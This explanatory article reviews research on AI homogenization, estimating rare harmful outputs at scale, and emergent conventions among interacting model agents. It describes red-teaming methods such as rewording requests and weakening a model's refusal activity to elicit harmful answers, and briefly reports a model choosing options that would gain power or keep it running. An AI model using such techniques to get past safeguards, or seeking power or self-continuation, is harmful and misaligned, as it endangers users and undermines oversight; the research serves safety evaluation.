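Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. In a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg (2024), many firms use equally accurate algorithms whose errors are unrelated. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100%. If the firms all share one algorithm, its errors remain no matter how many firms there are. Using several algorithms may also give unusual candidates more opportunities, so firms can learn about people a single algorithm would keep passing over.

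Employers gain less from using different language models than this model implies, because the language models' errors are related to some degree. Kim and colleagues compared hiring results with human ratings of the applicants. Firms were least likely to hire the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen language model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies, even compared with a more varied random selection, because the latest models' accuracy mattered more than their similarity.

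Hedden and Raghavan suggest that firms could keep the benefit of variety by combining many algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, though they doubt this is practical. Averaging cancels errors that differ between algorithms, but it would not remove a bias they all share, such as the preference for younger applicants.

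## Whether different models give the same open-ended answers

A hiring decision has only two outcomes, so a tester can count how often different models reject the same person. A request for a slogan, a poem or a gift idea has many acceptable answers, which makes sameness harder to measure. Suppose 500 bakeries ask a chatbot for a slogan and all get "Baked with love, every morning". A test that scores one answer at a time would give every bakery's slogan the same good mark and miss the repetition, which shows only when the slogans are compared.

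Testers measure variety by collecting many answers to the same request. They can compare repeated answers from one model to see how much variety its users get as a group, and compare answers from several models to see whether people who use different models also get different ideas.

### How variety is measured

Most studies use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this for two vectors *a* and *b*:

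cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a similarity near 0 means the answers are unrelated. The tester averages the similarity over all pairs of answers.

A high average similarity between answers can have causes other than repeated ideas. Two answers to the same request share a topic, and often a language, length and tone, all of which can make them more similar. An embedding model that learned mostly from English might also raise the average by placing all Japanese texts close together. Incoherent answers lower the average. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found that very small models seemed unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque because their answers had become incoherent.

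The average similarity also doesn't show how common each idea is. Suppose two answers have a similarity of 0.85 if they contain the same idea and 0.70 if they don't. If one idea appears in 80% of answers and two others appear in 10% each, two random answers share an idea 66% of the time, and the average similarity is 0.80. Answers that all contain the same idea, but paraphrase it more loosely, could have the same average.

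Testers can count ideas instead. They can use a clustering algorithm, which groups answers whose vectors are close together, or have a person or a language model label the idea in each answer. Clusters may reflect style, and their number depends on the algorithm's settings. Labels depend on how finely the labeller distinguishes ideas, for example whether a river and a stream count as one. A common summary is the effective number of ideas:

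exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers with idea *i*. Two equally common ideas give exactly 2. The set with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% gives 1.9, although one idea dominates it, so a tester should also report the share of the most common idea.

Another method, Jaccard similarity, needs no embeddings or labels. It divides the number of short letter sequences that two answers share by the number that appear in at least one of them. It misses ideas repeated in different words, and it treats shared stock phrases as similarity even when the ideas differ.

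### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is closely associated with the claim that models converge on the same open-ended answers. The researchers took real requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to select those with many valid answers. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 requests, from jokes about electric vehicles to ideas for a thesis. The main experiment used 100 of them. Three people checked each one, and at least two agreed that the request was open-ended in 89 cases.

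More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, and the main results cover 25 of them. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, reached 0.81. For comparison, random pairs of answers to different requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

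In a test with 42 models, paraphrasing a request made little difference to how similar the answers were. The average similarity was 0.82 for answers to the same wording and 0.78 for answers to different wordings of the same request.

Some answers matched word for word. Two models gave the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth, but both were Qwen models from Alibaba, so we can't infer much from this about models from different developers. A better example is that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which have different developers, used several of the same phrases to describe a set of iPhone cases. In the study's most prominent example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 25 models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time and reported just two main clusters. One compared time to a river and the other to a weaver.

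#### Human and automatic raters

Jiang and colleagues also examined whether automatic raters recognise that several answers can be equally good. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers on a five-point scale, and 25 compared the answers in each of 500 pairs, giving 31,250 judgements. People often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers compared average human ratings with scores from language models, reward models, and language models acting as judges. The automatic scores followed the human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed.

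This could make answers more alike, because if a reward model scores one of several equally liked answers higher than the rest, preference training will push a language model towards that answer. But the correlations would probably have fallen somewhat even with good automatic raters. When answers are similar in quality, their average ratings differ little, so chance accounts for more of the difference. Average ratings are also less precise when people disagree.

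### A reassessment of the evidence

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of the study's central results. They used answers from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues gave them, and collected new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

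#### Metaphors for time

The original plot reduced each answer's vector to two dimensions. In the new data, a two-dimensional plot kept only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers, so groups that are far apart in the full data could overlap in the plot. Three clustering methods applied to fuller versions of the vectors all found more than two clusters, though they disagreed about the number. On the original answers, one method found 4 clusters, another found 5, and the third found more than 40.

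Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each answer compared time to. It used only the text of the answers:

| Time compared to | New answers (15 models) | Original answers (43 models) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The shares for the new answers add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. The other metaphors included a sculptor, a fire, a train, a candle and a glacier. Many were rare, and none formed a second large cluster.

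This refutes the description of the answers as two clusters, but hardly makes them more varied. Someone who asked one of the 43 original models for a metaphor would get a river nine times out of ten. Many of the rare metaphors in the new data also came from answers that listed several. Counting only the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river, and the effective number of metaphors fell from 6.2 to 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated and dispute only the description.

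Their stronger objection is that time was an unusually favourable example. They tested eleven other topics, such as love, travel and the Internet, all chosen before they collected any data. Individual models gave more similar answers about time than about any other topic. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, still a large share but far less than 90%.

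#### A stricter baseline

The original baseline compared answers to different requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an essay about oxygen. Almost any two relevant answers to the same request would be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how similar answers to the same request were when they used different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified different ideas by clustering the answers to 50 requests and by having Claude Fable 5 label the answers to 15.

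| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Pairs above 0.7 | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, same model (original study) | | 81% | 61% |

A similarity of 0.7 is therefore ordinary even for answers with different ideas. A smaller effect remains under the stricter baseline, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. However, the original figure is for pairs from a single model, while the pairs with different ideas came from a pool of many models, so a model's own style may account for part of the remaining gap.

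The surviving effect also doesn't show that models repeat themselves more than people do. A baseline made up only of pairs with different ideas would be too low for any group that repeats some ideas, including people. If half of all human writers compared time to a river, their answers would probably exceed that baseline too. Comparing models with people requires knowing how often people repeat an idea, and the original study collected no human answers.

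Another of the original results has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models. If each model's answers were distinct from the others', all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 of the 25 models would be represented if the answers were completely mixed. Eight lies between these extremes, but nobody knows how many writers would be represented if 25 truly varied writers had answered instead.

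#### Prompting for variety

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to address the problem in training, because most answers stayed similar even with min-p, a method of choosing words that is meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one method does not show that others would fail. An earlier reanalysis by some of the same researchers also found that people who compared texts written with and without min-p did not see more variety in the min-p texts.

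They then tried five new wordings of the request for a metaphor. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to think of the metaphor that most language models would choose and then take a different approach. Each wording increased variety in 80% to 92% of 108 comparisons, which covered twelve topics and several measures based on embeddings.

The evidence that prompting produces new ideas is weaker. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to about 40% or more, so the 48% and 35% figures cover different portions of the answers. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.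 The results do show that users, or companies that add hidden instructions, can change how varied the answers are without retraining a model.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the Artificial Hivemind, but they leave open whether it is real. The newer models they tested gave answers about as similar as those in the original study, with an average similarity of 0.81 within a model. They think the most valuable next step is to collect human answers to the same requests. They tried this on a small scale but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

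### Comparing models with people

Davey and colleagues made such a comparison with different requests. They chose 390 prompts, in 13 languages, that at least three people had answered in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each of 23 open models answered every prompt 50 times.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model | 0.857 |
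| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because one person can't answer a prompt 50 times from scratch. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, one of the three languages the models were worst at translating into. The first row also matters because many people use the same chatbot, and together they get less variety than they would from separate human advisers. Switching to another model recovers about half of the difference.

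Davey and colleagues also found that a model's own answers were more alike than people's when they used two other embedding models and when they compared letter sequences, so these differences don't depend only on the embedding model. When they compared letter sequences, the similarity was 0.275 for answers from the same model and 0.133 for answers from different people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have affected the result, but cutting all answers to 500 characters hardly changed it.

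These checks covered only answers from the same model. The gap in similarity between answers from different models and answers from different people was measured with only one embedding model, on texts of very different lengths. Davey and colleagues also didn't label ideas, so part of the gap may come from a polished chatbot style that the models share. This seems plausible given Schaeffer and colleagues' figures. Even when models gave different ideas, their answers had a median similarity of at least 0.70, higher than the human average of 0.657. But the two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is only rough.

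Davey and colleagues found that the better a model translated into a language, the less varied its answers were compared with people's. This is a correlation, and they don't claim that greater competence causes sameness. If it holds more widely, better support for smaller languages could make answers in those languages more uniform.

### What happens when people write with AI

Similar answers from models matter less if people treat them as a starting point and develop them in different directions. An early experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) tested this by giving some short-story writers plot ideas from a generative AI while others wrote without help. The stories written with AI ideas got higher ratings for creativity and enjoyment but were significantly more similar to each other. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes this as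 a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while the stories as a whole become less novel.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that working with AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). Results varied considerably between experiments, and removing one outlier reduced the estimate to 0.66. Six experiments from four studies are also a small basis for a general claim about creative work.

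The size of the effect should depend on how many people use the same assistant. Suppose that two writers become more alike only if both use it. If 10% of writers use the assistant, this affects 1% of all pairs. At 50% it affects 25% of pairs, and at 90%, 81%. The effect is therefore larger in an experiment where everyone in one group gets AI ideas than it would be in a society with few users. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), diversity declined as more people worked with the same AI agent, although individual pieces were better and took less effort. More varied agents and closer interaction between person and agent helped preserve diversity.

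An extension of Doshi and Hauser's experiment also suggests that the loss of diversity is avoidable. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), researchers used ten different AI personas to generate 300 story plots and gave these to writers. The writers' stories were about as diverse as those written without AI, and possibly more diverse when each writer received a single plot. Personas often fail to represent real populations, but here the plots only had to differ from one another. The result suggests that much of the narrowing comes from giving everyone ideas from the same source.

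#### Outside the laboratory

Outside experiments, there is much less evidence on whether human work is narrowing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* cites an analysis of 67.9 million research papers from 1980 to 2024 as a sign that AI helps individual scientists while narrowing science as a whole. But that analysis covers all kinds of AI methods, including machine learning from long before chatbots. Scientists also choose whether to use these methods. If the methods are most useful for topics with plenty of data, scientists who use them may cluster around those topics even if AI doesn't influence their ideas.

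Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to similar answers could make people's thinking more uniform, but they tested models' output, not its effect on readers. A good field test would follow the same people's writing before and after they started using an assistant and compare it with the writing of similar people who didn't use one. Without that comparison, a researcher couldn't tell the influence of AI from ordinary changes in writing style.

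## How rare failures add up across many users

Fifty answers to the same request are enough to show that a model repeats itself. They reveal almost nothing about a failure that occurs once in a million answers, such as giving someone instructions for making a dangerous substance. A failure that rare also hardly changes the average score on an individual-level test. But people use popular models billions of times. If each use has a probability *p* of failure and the uses are independent, the probability of at least one failure in *n* uses is

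1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here 1 − *p* is the probability that one use goes well, and its *n*th power is the probability that they all do. When *p* is one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Uses | Average number of failures | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

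If a failure occurs on average once in a million uses, a test of 1,000 prompts would miss it 999 times out of 1,000. A million uses would produce no failures 37% of the time, because the average of one includes times when they produce two or more.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If each user sent only one message a week, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 1,200 failures a week. Real use is much heavier. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.5 billion messages a day, which would mean about 2,500 failures a day at the same rate.

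A few thousand rude answers among billions are a minor problem, and the rate is the useful figure for failures like these. The probability of at least one failure matters when a single one could do serious harm.

### What a test without failures can rule out

A tester who finds no failures in *n* trials can still calculate how high the true rate might be. The usual method is to find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

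(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the "rule of three", if a test of n prompts produces no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the tester can say only that the rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, 1.2 billion messages would produce 3.6 million failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million prompts without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

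The rule also requires the test prompts to be a random sample of real use, so three million variations on a few hundred questions would not be enough.

### Why the worst prompts matter most

Prompts differ greatly in how likely they are to produce a failure. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 produces a harmful answer half the time, while all others do so once in ten million times. The average failure rate is then about 5.1 in a million, and the dangerous prompts cause 98% of the failures. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including a dangerous one. If it includes none, the tester would put the rate at one in ten million, even after collecting unlimited answers to every test prompt, and would expect 100 failures in a billion uses instead of about 5,100.

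The formula still works here if *p* is the true average, but that average depends mostly on prompts that a small test is unlikely to contain.

The same prompt can also produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five open models that had been through safety training. They first took one answer per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request. These are the shares of requests that led to a harmful answer:

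| Model | One answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the last column may be too high. Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes add up just as real failures do. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, those mistakes alone could account for Olmo's entire 17.9%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

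Small changes in wording also had large effects. The researchers had Grok-3, a model from xAI, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to get around the safety training. For one hateful request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated failure probability was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewrite. To check such estimates, they sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewrites. A safety score based on one wording therefore does little to predict how the model will respond when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

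### Forecasting from the highest failure probabilities

A developer can't test a billion prompts before releasing a model, but the most dangerous prompts in a small test may show how dangerous the worst ones in a larger set will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's own models.

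The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability of each test prompt. A prompt that has never produced a failure can still have a measurable probability of doing so.
2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
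4. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in 100,000 or one in a million would reach, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, which gives the straight line. They support the choice with an analogy to how models improve with more training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

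As an example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. A straight line means that it falls by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst prompt | Source |
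|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen failure probability. It also gives the probability of at least one failure when each prompt gets one answer:

1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the failure probability of prompt *i*, and Π means the terms are multiplied together. This is the formula from the start of the section without assuming that all prompts are equally risky.

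#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results for 10,000 to 500,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. As a simple alternative, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which lets ordinary prompts determine the forecast for the worst ones. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, where an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

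| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability among the new prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method was clearly better, but its errors were still large, since an error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. The method came within a factor of ten of the highest failure probability 72% of the time, so some other forecasts must have missed by far more. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error was less than two percentage points. The method also underestimated the highest probability in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

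In most of these tests, a "failure" was one specific sentence or keyword, because a tester can read its probability directly from the model. But a model can give the same information in many other words, so the researchers also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with sampled answers, counting any answer that contained a keyword for the topic. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst would have given an error of a factor of three. However, the failure probabilities in this test were higher, which makes a small relative error easier to achieve.

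The method also worked on prompts that were not written to cause harm. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, such as a medical or sales assistant, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose an answer that would give it more power or keep it running. For the worst set of instructions, the forecast probability was off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve forecast. The test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when carrying out real tasks.

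None of the tests extended the line by more than three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires six. Jones and colleagues think their method could make this jump, but a line fitted to ten points can easily have a slope off by a third. In the example above, the forecast for the worst of a billion prompts is 29%, and an error of that size would change it to 11% or 50%. This range assumes that the line stays straight, which nobody has checked at that scale.

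### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Forecasts like these start from the failure probability of each test prompt, which takes many answers to measure by sampling. If a prompt produces a failure once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 500 will contain no failure 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed with importance sampling, which collects answers from a less safe version of the model and then corrects for the difference between the two versions.

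To make the less safe version, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two is closely linked to refusing, and weakening it makes the model refuse less often. They sample *k* answers from this version and estimate the original model's failure probability as

(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *h* is 1 if answer *x*ᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and *q* is the probability that the less safe version would. If the less safe version gives harmful answers half the time, 500 answers contain about 250 harmful ones. If each of these is 5,000 times less likely in the original model, it counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The estimated rate is then (250/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000.

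The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This comparison is weak for the rarest failures because the ordinary estimates came from 10,000 answers, which contain only one failure on average when the rate is one in 10,000. Some estimates for individual prompts are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low for any practical amount of ordinary sampling to confirm. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers can use it only on open models or with the developer's help.

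#### Results on unseen prompts

Angell and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could predict the risk of prompts they had not measured. They calculated the probability that at least one of *n* new prompts would have a failure probability above a chosen threshold:

1 − *F*ⁿ

Here *F* is the share of test prompts at or below the threshold. If 1% of test prompts are above it, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will be above it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The researchers used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites as a test set and closely predicted the risk of the other 70%.

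This was an easy check because all the rewrites came from the same 309 requests. With 25 rewrites per request, nearly every request had at least one in the test set, so the "unseen" prompts were mostly new wordings of requests the researchers had already measured. Keeping all the rewrites of some requests out of the test set would have been a better check. The calculation also can't predict a prompt more dangerous than any in the test set. That requires an extrapolation like the one Jones and colleagues use.

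#### Other methods

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful answers to build and tune their less safe version, and these are hard to find when failures are very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the model towards the failure, using a signal that measures how close an answer is to it. They tested the method on more than 300 events with reliable reference figures, some as rare as one in a billion. In the group of events that was easiest to check, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the computation used for training. But the two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and events chosen for their easily verified probabilities may be simpler than real safety failures.

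Any method that samples from an altered model can miss a type of failure that the altered model rarely produces. Liu and colleagues avoid this by sampling only from the original model. They start many answers at once and pause them at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. For example, if 4 of 100 partial answers look risky, the method might continue with 50 risky and 50 ordinary ones. The 50 risky ones together still count for 4% of the total, so the copying doesn't inflate the estimated failure rate on average.

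Some methods for estimating the rate of a rare failure return exactly zero when they don't find one, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They compared methods on very small models, and the best one depended on how harmful underestimates were relative to overestimates. A method that tended to overestimate could do best when underestimates were much more harmful, as they would be for a catastrophic failure.

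### When future use differs from the test

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues both assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they don't account for changes in what people ask. In the earlier example, one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous. Suppose a trick for getting around safety training spreads online and raises that share to one in 1,000. The expected number of failures in a billion uses would rise from about 5,100 to 500,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

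Developers can make the test more realistic by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. They report that, in a study of GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted whether a type of failure would become more or less common 92% of the time, counting only types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This result would be less impressive if most of those rates moved in the same direction, because always predicting that direction would also do well.

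Public conversations may be good enough for a rough estimate of how often a model fails in real use. OpenAI compared failure rates on WildChat, the public collection that supplied the requests for *Artificial Hivemind*, with rates in its own products. In 95% of cases, the two rates were within a factor of about 11 of each other. That margin is wide, but it is small compared with the differences between types of failure, whose rates varied by a factor of 10,000.

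Old conversations still can't show how people will react to a new model. People will give a more capable model new tasks, and those who want to misuse it will look for its particular weaknesses. Jones and colleagues leave both problems to later research.

Users can also raise the risk by repeating or sharing prompts. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time, someone who tries it 60 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. If that person posts the prompt online and 10,000 others try it once each, about 500 of them will get a harmful answer. If several models share a weakness, the same prompt may produce harmful answers from all of them.

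Failures can be correlated for other reasons, and then the formula at the start of this section no longer holds. Suppose a faulty update is live on one day in 1,000 and makes one answer in 1,000 harmful, while the model never fails on other days. The long-run failure rate is one in a million, as in the first table. With a million uses a day, the probability of any failure on a given day is 0.1% instead of 63%, but a day with the faulty update has about 1,000 failures. A test run on any other day would find none, even with many millions of prompts.

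Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts after release, as real prompts arrive. This would help with gradual changes in use, but much less with a faulty model update, which could affect thousands of people before the developer had enough new data to revise the forecast.

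## How groups of interacting models reach outcomes none prefers alone

The failures in the previous section added up across conversations that had no effect on each other. When models exchange messages, one model's answer becomes part of another's input, and a small tendency can grow or change direction as it spreads through the group. Developers already build such groups, for example by having several copies of a model, which researchers call agents, debate a question or vote on an answer.

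An interaction test compares what an agent prefers alone with what the group settles on:

1. Ask the model many times to choose between some options, with no information about earlier choices.
2. Put copies of the model in a group, with fixed rules about who meets whom and what each agent sees.
3. Run the group many times from the beginning, since a single outcome may be luck, and count how often it settles on each option.
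4. Compare these shares with those from the first step.

Collective bias is a lean in the group's outcomes, measured separately from each model's lean when asked alone. Groups often lean more strongly than their members for purely mathematical reasons. If 25 agents each choose an option 55% of the time and the majority decides, the group chooses it 69% of the time. A lean in a group of neutral agents, or a group lean opposite to that of its members, is more surprising because majority voting alone would produce neither.

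### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) ran this test with the naming game, which researchers had used to study how people come to agree on names. A group usually had 24 copies of the same model. At each step, a program picked two copies at random and had each choose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both copies gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50.

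Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters, with the letter each player chose and the points scored. The available letters were listed in random order each time, so position couldn't favor any letter. The prompt didn't mention a group, and agents got no reward for agreeing with anyone but their current partner.

All four models tested still reached group-wide agreement when they had ten letters to choose from. Three did so within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many encounters as the group has agents. Llama 2 70B, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

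Agreement spreads because agents tend to keep a letter that matches their partner's and switch when it doesn't. In a version with only two letters, agents based on Llama 3.1 70B kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a first encounter in which the letters matched. After a mismatch, they switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time. A letter that gets slightly ahead by luck therefore appears in more encounters, and more agents adopt it until all of them use it.

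#### Neutral agents and biased groups

If luck alone decided the winner, each letter would win equally often. To check this, Flint Ashery and colleagues ran 40 groups per model with only the letters Q and M. They also had each model choose between the two 5,000 or 10,000 times with an empty memory:

| Model | Chose M when asked alone | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
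| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the models had a statistically significant preference when asked alone. A preference too small to detect might still have determined the outcome in some groups, but it can't explain the result for Llama 3, which chose M slightly less than half the time.

The evidence for Claude is weak, because unbiased groups would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The choice of letters also matters. Llama 3 groups settled on X over Y in all 40 runs, but on F over J in only 24, a split that could easily be chance.

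The bias comes from how agents react to their history. These are the probabilities that a Llama 3.1 agent switched to its partner's last letter at its third encounter:

| First two encounters | Partner's last letter was M | Partner's last letter was Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches, with the agent changing letters in between | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |

An agent with no preference would have the same probability in both columns. Llama 3.1 was more likely to switch to M than to Q, which raised the share of M from about half in the first two encounters to 56% in the third. From then on, agents met M more often, matched on it more often and had more reason to keep it.

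The agents were therefore neutral with an empty memory but biased after certain experiences, which the usual individual-level test doesn't cover. A tester could detect this bias by giving a single agent every possible history. With two words and a memory of five encounters, there are 1,365 histories, including the empty one. But to forecast which word would win, the tester would also need to know how often each history occurs, and that depends on the group. For example, Llama 3.1 chose M 48.7% of the time at the second encounter, so a forecast based on that step would have picked the wrong winner.

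Instruction tuning doesn't seem to be the cause. The base version of Llama 3.1 chose each of two random strings about equally often when its memory was empty, but chose one of them 63% of the time in its second encounter.

#### How a few agents can overturn a convention

In a further experiment, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups that already agreed on one letter and made some of the agents use the other letter every time, whatever their partners did. They then looked for the smallest number of these committed agents that could make the whole group switch:

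| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |

Conventions that groups tend to reach on their own are also harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, while one among 48 was enough to switch a Llama 3 group from Q to M. At the other extreme, overturning a convention took 16 of 24 agents, a two-thirds majority. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

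The figures are rough because they come from only ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3. Llama 3's agents also remembered only three encounters instead of five. For the other models, the switch had to happen within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed given more time.

### What changes as the group grows

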